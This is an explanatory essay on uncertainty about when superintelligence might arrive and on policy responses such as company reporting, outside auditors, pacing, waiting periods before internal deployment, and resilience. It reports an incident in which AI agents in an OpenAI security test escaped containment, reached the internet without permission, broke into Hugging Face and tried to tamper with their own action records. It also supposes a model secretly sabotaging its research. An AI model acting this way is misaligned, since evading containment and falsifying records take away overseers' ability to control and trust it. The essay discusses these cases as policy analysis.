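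Forecasts can also influence these choices. Lifland and colleagues use theirs to argue for a pause, and if companies took that advice, nobody would find out whether AI could have taken over AI research in 2027.

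## Why does the uncertainty matter for safety?

Some safeguards against advanced AI would take years to build, and nobody knows whether there will be enough time. The speed of the transition from AGI to superintelligence also matters, because a fast transition would leave little time to learn from AGI before something far more capable replaces it. But acting on a predicted date that turns out to be too early could delay useful technology and give governments or companies too much power.

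### What a fast transition would change

Suppose superintelligence arrives in 2035. If AGI arrives in 2028, people have seven years to study how such systems fail and to write rules for them. If AGI arrives in the summer of 2034, they have about a year at most, which is much more dangerous.

Chan and colleagues describe three ways an intelligence explosion could increase the risks. One is that threats could develop faster than defences. In computer security, AI might speed up both about equally, because both are digital. In biology, AI could help design viruses as well as vaccines, but a virus copies itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, ship it and give it to each patient.

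Human decisions are also hard to speed up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a thought experiment in which the events of the twentieth century happen ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that a decision within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

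People could also lose control of the research. As AI does more of it, people have fewer chances to notice faults and may lose the expertise to fix them. A flawed system could then corrupt the training of its successors. Suppose investigators need six months to discover that a model has been sabotaging its work. They would find out before the next model was finished if each took a year to build, but if each took two months, the company would already have built three more with the flawed model's help.

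In July 2026, AI agents got around containment during a test at OpenAI. The company had given roughly 1,200 agents computer-security tests to complete in isolation from one another. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of their own actions. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman paused OpenAI's model training as a result. These agents were not designing a successor, but if agents that were doing so tampered with their records, it would be much harder to trace a flaw from one generation to the next.

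The third risk is that one company or state could gain a decisive lead. Suppose a company is three months ahead of its rival. If it automates research first and progress becomes ten times as fast, it would make 30 months' worth of progress at today's pace before its rival does the same. A state could turn such a lead into a military advantage, and rivals who saw this coming might threaten or attack first. Automation would also make it easier to seize a government, which now requires the cooperation of many soldiers and officials.

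Chan and colleagues also give reasons why the transition might go better:

- AI could become superhuman in a few fields first, which would give people more time.
- Experiments, supply chains and regulation could slow the effects of even a generally superhuman AI.
- AI could speed up safety research and help governments respond.
- Rivals could copy advances quickly enough to prevent a decisive lead, and some advances could favour defence.

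These possibilities lower the risk, but some have drawbacks. Superhuman hacking would be dangerous even if the AI were poor at everything else. Quick copying would help preserve the balance of power between states, but it would also give dangerous abilities to more people. AI can speed up safety research only if people can trust its results, and Chan and colleagues consider the reliable use of AI for oversight an unsolved problem.

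### If nobody knows when, is there no hurry?

Superintelligence could arrive early as well as late, so uncertainty about the date is not a reason to delay preparations. Suppose there is a 20% chance that it arrives within three years, and a safeguard, such as a capable inspection agency, takes four years to build. The 20% is not an extreme assumption, since even Erdil gives a 10–20% chance of an intelligence explosion in that time. If the government starts building the agency today, there is still at least a 20% chance that it will be too late.

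Waiting increases that chance. The table assumes, for illustration, that each year after the third adds another seven percentage points.

| When work starts | When the safeguard is ready | Chance that superintelligence comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Today | In 4 years | 27% |
| In 1 year | In 5 years | 34% |
| In 2 years | In 6 years | 41% |
| When superintelligence is clearly 1 year away | 3 years too late | 100% |

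Starting today instead of in two years makes the safeguard 14 percentage points more likely to be ready in time. If it would fully prevent some harm, the earlier start is worthwhile when that harm is more than about seven times the extra cost of starting early:

1 ÷ 0.14 ≈ 7

A safeguard against a catastrophe passes this test easily if it is cheap but may fail if it is very costly, so the same forecast can justify setting up an inspection agency without justifying a ban on new models.

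Some preparations can wait, because advanced AI might help with them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accepts that an aligned superintelligence, one that reliably does what people intend, could solve some of the problems. But other problems would arise before it existed, and countries would have to agree in advance on how to share power, because a country that already had a decisive lead would have little reason to give it up.

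### What are the costs of acting too early?

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan set out the case against drastic measures in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (2026). One of their examples is encryption software. The US government once restricted its export, and started a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some, because it feared that criminals would use it. Courts and later governments lifted the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

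Kapoor and Narayanan expect restrictions on AI to be harder to enforce than those on nuclear weapons. Bombs need enriched uranium, which is difficult to get, but the main techniques for building AI are widely known, and competitors can match the best models within months. To keep dangerous abilities from spreading, governments might have to control which models companies release, then which research they publish, and perhaps where researchers can work. Governments could permanently expand their power in response to a danger that might not appear for decades.

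Chan and colleagues warn that a government could similarly abuse badly designed rules to slow down every company except its favourite. Delay also does direct harm. If AI would have led to a treatment that saves 100,000 lives a year, getting it a year later would mean 100,000 more deaths. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, opposes a complete pause partly because of AI's benefits and partly because authoritarian states could build powerful AI first.

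Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that drastic interventions would make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology, like electricity or the internet. But in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan says this view is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. Their argument is a good reason to avoid drastic rules for ordinary AI products, but it leaves open what to do about AI that builds its own successors.

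### Reporting and outside assessors

The least restrictive proposal is to make companies report how much of their AI research is automated, how fast their algorithms are improving, how people oversee the AI used inside the company, and what goes wrong. Chan and colleagues want this information to go to governments and outside auditors. Companies use new research systems internally first, so an intelligence explosion could begin before outsiders noticed, and existing reporting laws don't adequately cover internal use.

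Narayanan points out that such figures are easy to misread. When Anthropic published a chart in September 2026 showing AI doing a rapidly growing share of its research, he replied that delegating tasks to AI is not the same as automating research, and that neither is the same as faster progress or an intelligence explosion. Many software teams already have AI write nearly all their code, but they release software only moderately faster, and it isn't clear that users are better off. This is a good reason to make companies report the pace of progress as well as the share of work that AI does.

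Reports are also only as reliable as the companies that write them. Amodei therefore proposes a law that would require three things for the most advanced models:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they start training a new model or using it internally.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models.
- Evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees.

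Chan and colleagues compare this to the supervision of American nuclear power plants and banks. METR's access to Anthropic was voluntary, so METR risked losing it by criticising the company's redactions. A legal right of access would largely remove that risk, though lawmakers would still have to decide who may see trade secrets.

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that big companies would shape the rules to their own advantage. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports his argument that the plan creates fixed costs that large companies can absorb but makers of many small, custom models cannot. A $5 million audit, for example, would take 0.05% of a company's revenue if it earns $10 billion, but half if it earns $10 million.

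The objection is weaker if the rules cover only the most advanced models, as Amodei proposes. Chan and colleagues also think the strictest requirements are most justified for companies at the frontier of automated research or above some level of capability. VandeHei and Allen mention another reply, that small models can be dangerous too, especially if people can download and modify them. But this reply partly supports Sacks, because it is a reason to extend the rules to the small developers he worries about.

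Amodei would also let the government block training or releases that pose an unacceptable risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports this power but expects disputes over how it is used, because the science of measuring such risks is immature. He still prefers government control to letting companies judge the risks of their own work.

### How much time would pacing buy?

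Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, define pacing as controlling when companies develop AI above a given level of capability. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), which now has 1,386 signatories, employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for this. The employees asked for the ability to slow down if necessary, not for an immediate slowdown. This makes sense when the timing of superintelligence is unknown, because the tools take time to develop and governments don't have to use them if progress stalls.

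The signatories want governments involved because each company is under pressure not to slow down alone. Axios compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, where everyone would be better off cooperating but each has a reason not to. Ilya Sutskever, a signatory who heads the company Safe Superintelligence, added that pacing works only if it is international and that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

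Under Amodei's main proposal, a company that trained a significantly better model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. This is meant to prevent AI from building its own successors without human intervention or understanding. Narayanan, who doubts that an intelligence explosion is close, also considers this closed loop a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power a company uses.

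annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, describes how a regulator could enforce such a wait. The company sends an auditor a short digital fingerprint of the model's exact weights, and until the period ends it may use that version only for safety testing. Training could continue in the meantime. If the law stopped training as well, companies would have a reason to submit fewer versions for testing.

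Anthropic will try a 14-day waiting period and has delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lifland estimated the effects of both steps with the AI Futures Project's model. Gould and Bostock (2026) applied the same model to superintelligence in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
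|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |

Lifland's figures are medians with wide uncertainty, and he thinks the estimate of two to three days is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic delayed only one training run. Its researchers can keep using existing models and improving their methods, so they lose little of the six weeks.

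The 2–3 days measure only how long dangerous capabilities were postponed, not everything Anthropic gained. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. No incident had prompted the delay. If better security prevented the model's theft, that could be worth far more than a few days' postponement.

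A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every new model, and slower research on one generation postpones the next. But researchers can keep working with the best model that has completed its wait, which is only slightly worse than the newest one. In September Amodei hoped that pacing might provide "an extra year or two". A delay of 126 days, about a third of a year, would lower the chance that a safeguard started today comes too late from 27% to about 25% in the earlier example.

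Some critics consider this far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI companies to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He likens the 14-day wait to slowing to 85 km/h when the driver should stop. Lifland also wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by negotiations with China, because he thinks making the risk very small would take many years.

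Critics of a slowdown only in the United States usually object that China would take the lead. Lifland and colleagues reply that a US slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced technology to steal. This helps only to the extent that Chinese companies depend on American work. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so the United States might be able to wait two or three months without China's agreement, but probably could not slow down for years.

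So far the commitments are voluntary. The companies signed an accord at the White House on 29 September, but VandeHei and Allen report that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay there were no new laws and no real enforcement. Amodei wants any federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees, but objects that Anthropic's strategy of leading the industry in order to improve its safety standards also encourages competitors to race towards superintelligence.

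### Preparing without knowing the date

Kapoor and Narayanan put more weight on resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Governments could pay experts to find weaknesses in the computer systems of hospitals, schools and power grids, and use AI to help fix them. They could also require better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which would make it harder to create a dangerous virus with or without AI. These measures would be useful whenever superintelligence arrives, and even if it never does.

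Resilience is slow to build because it needs money and cooperation from legislatures, agencies and thousands of organisations. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government is bad at this kind of work, which helps explain why orders aimed at a few AI companies look more attractive. Resilience also works better against some dangers than others. Secure hospital computers are a good defence against criminals who use AI, but would do little about a flawed system that is training its successor inside an AI company.

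Kapoor and Narayanan are open to some restrictions. They think testing models before release could give defenders more time to prepare, if governments do it well. But if restrictions delay the spread of dangerous abilities by only a few months, the benefit depends on how many hospitals and power grids defenders secure in that time.
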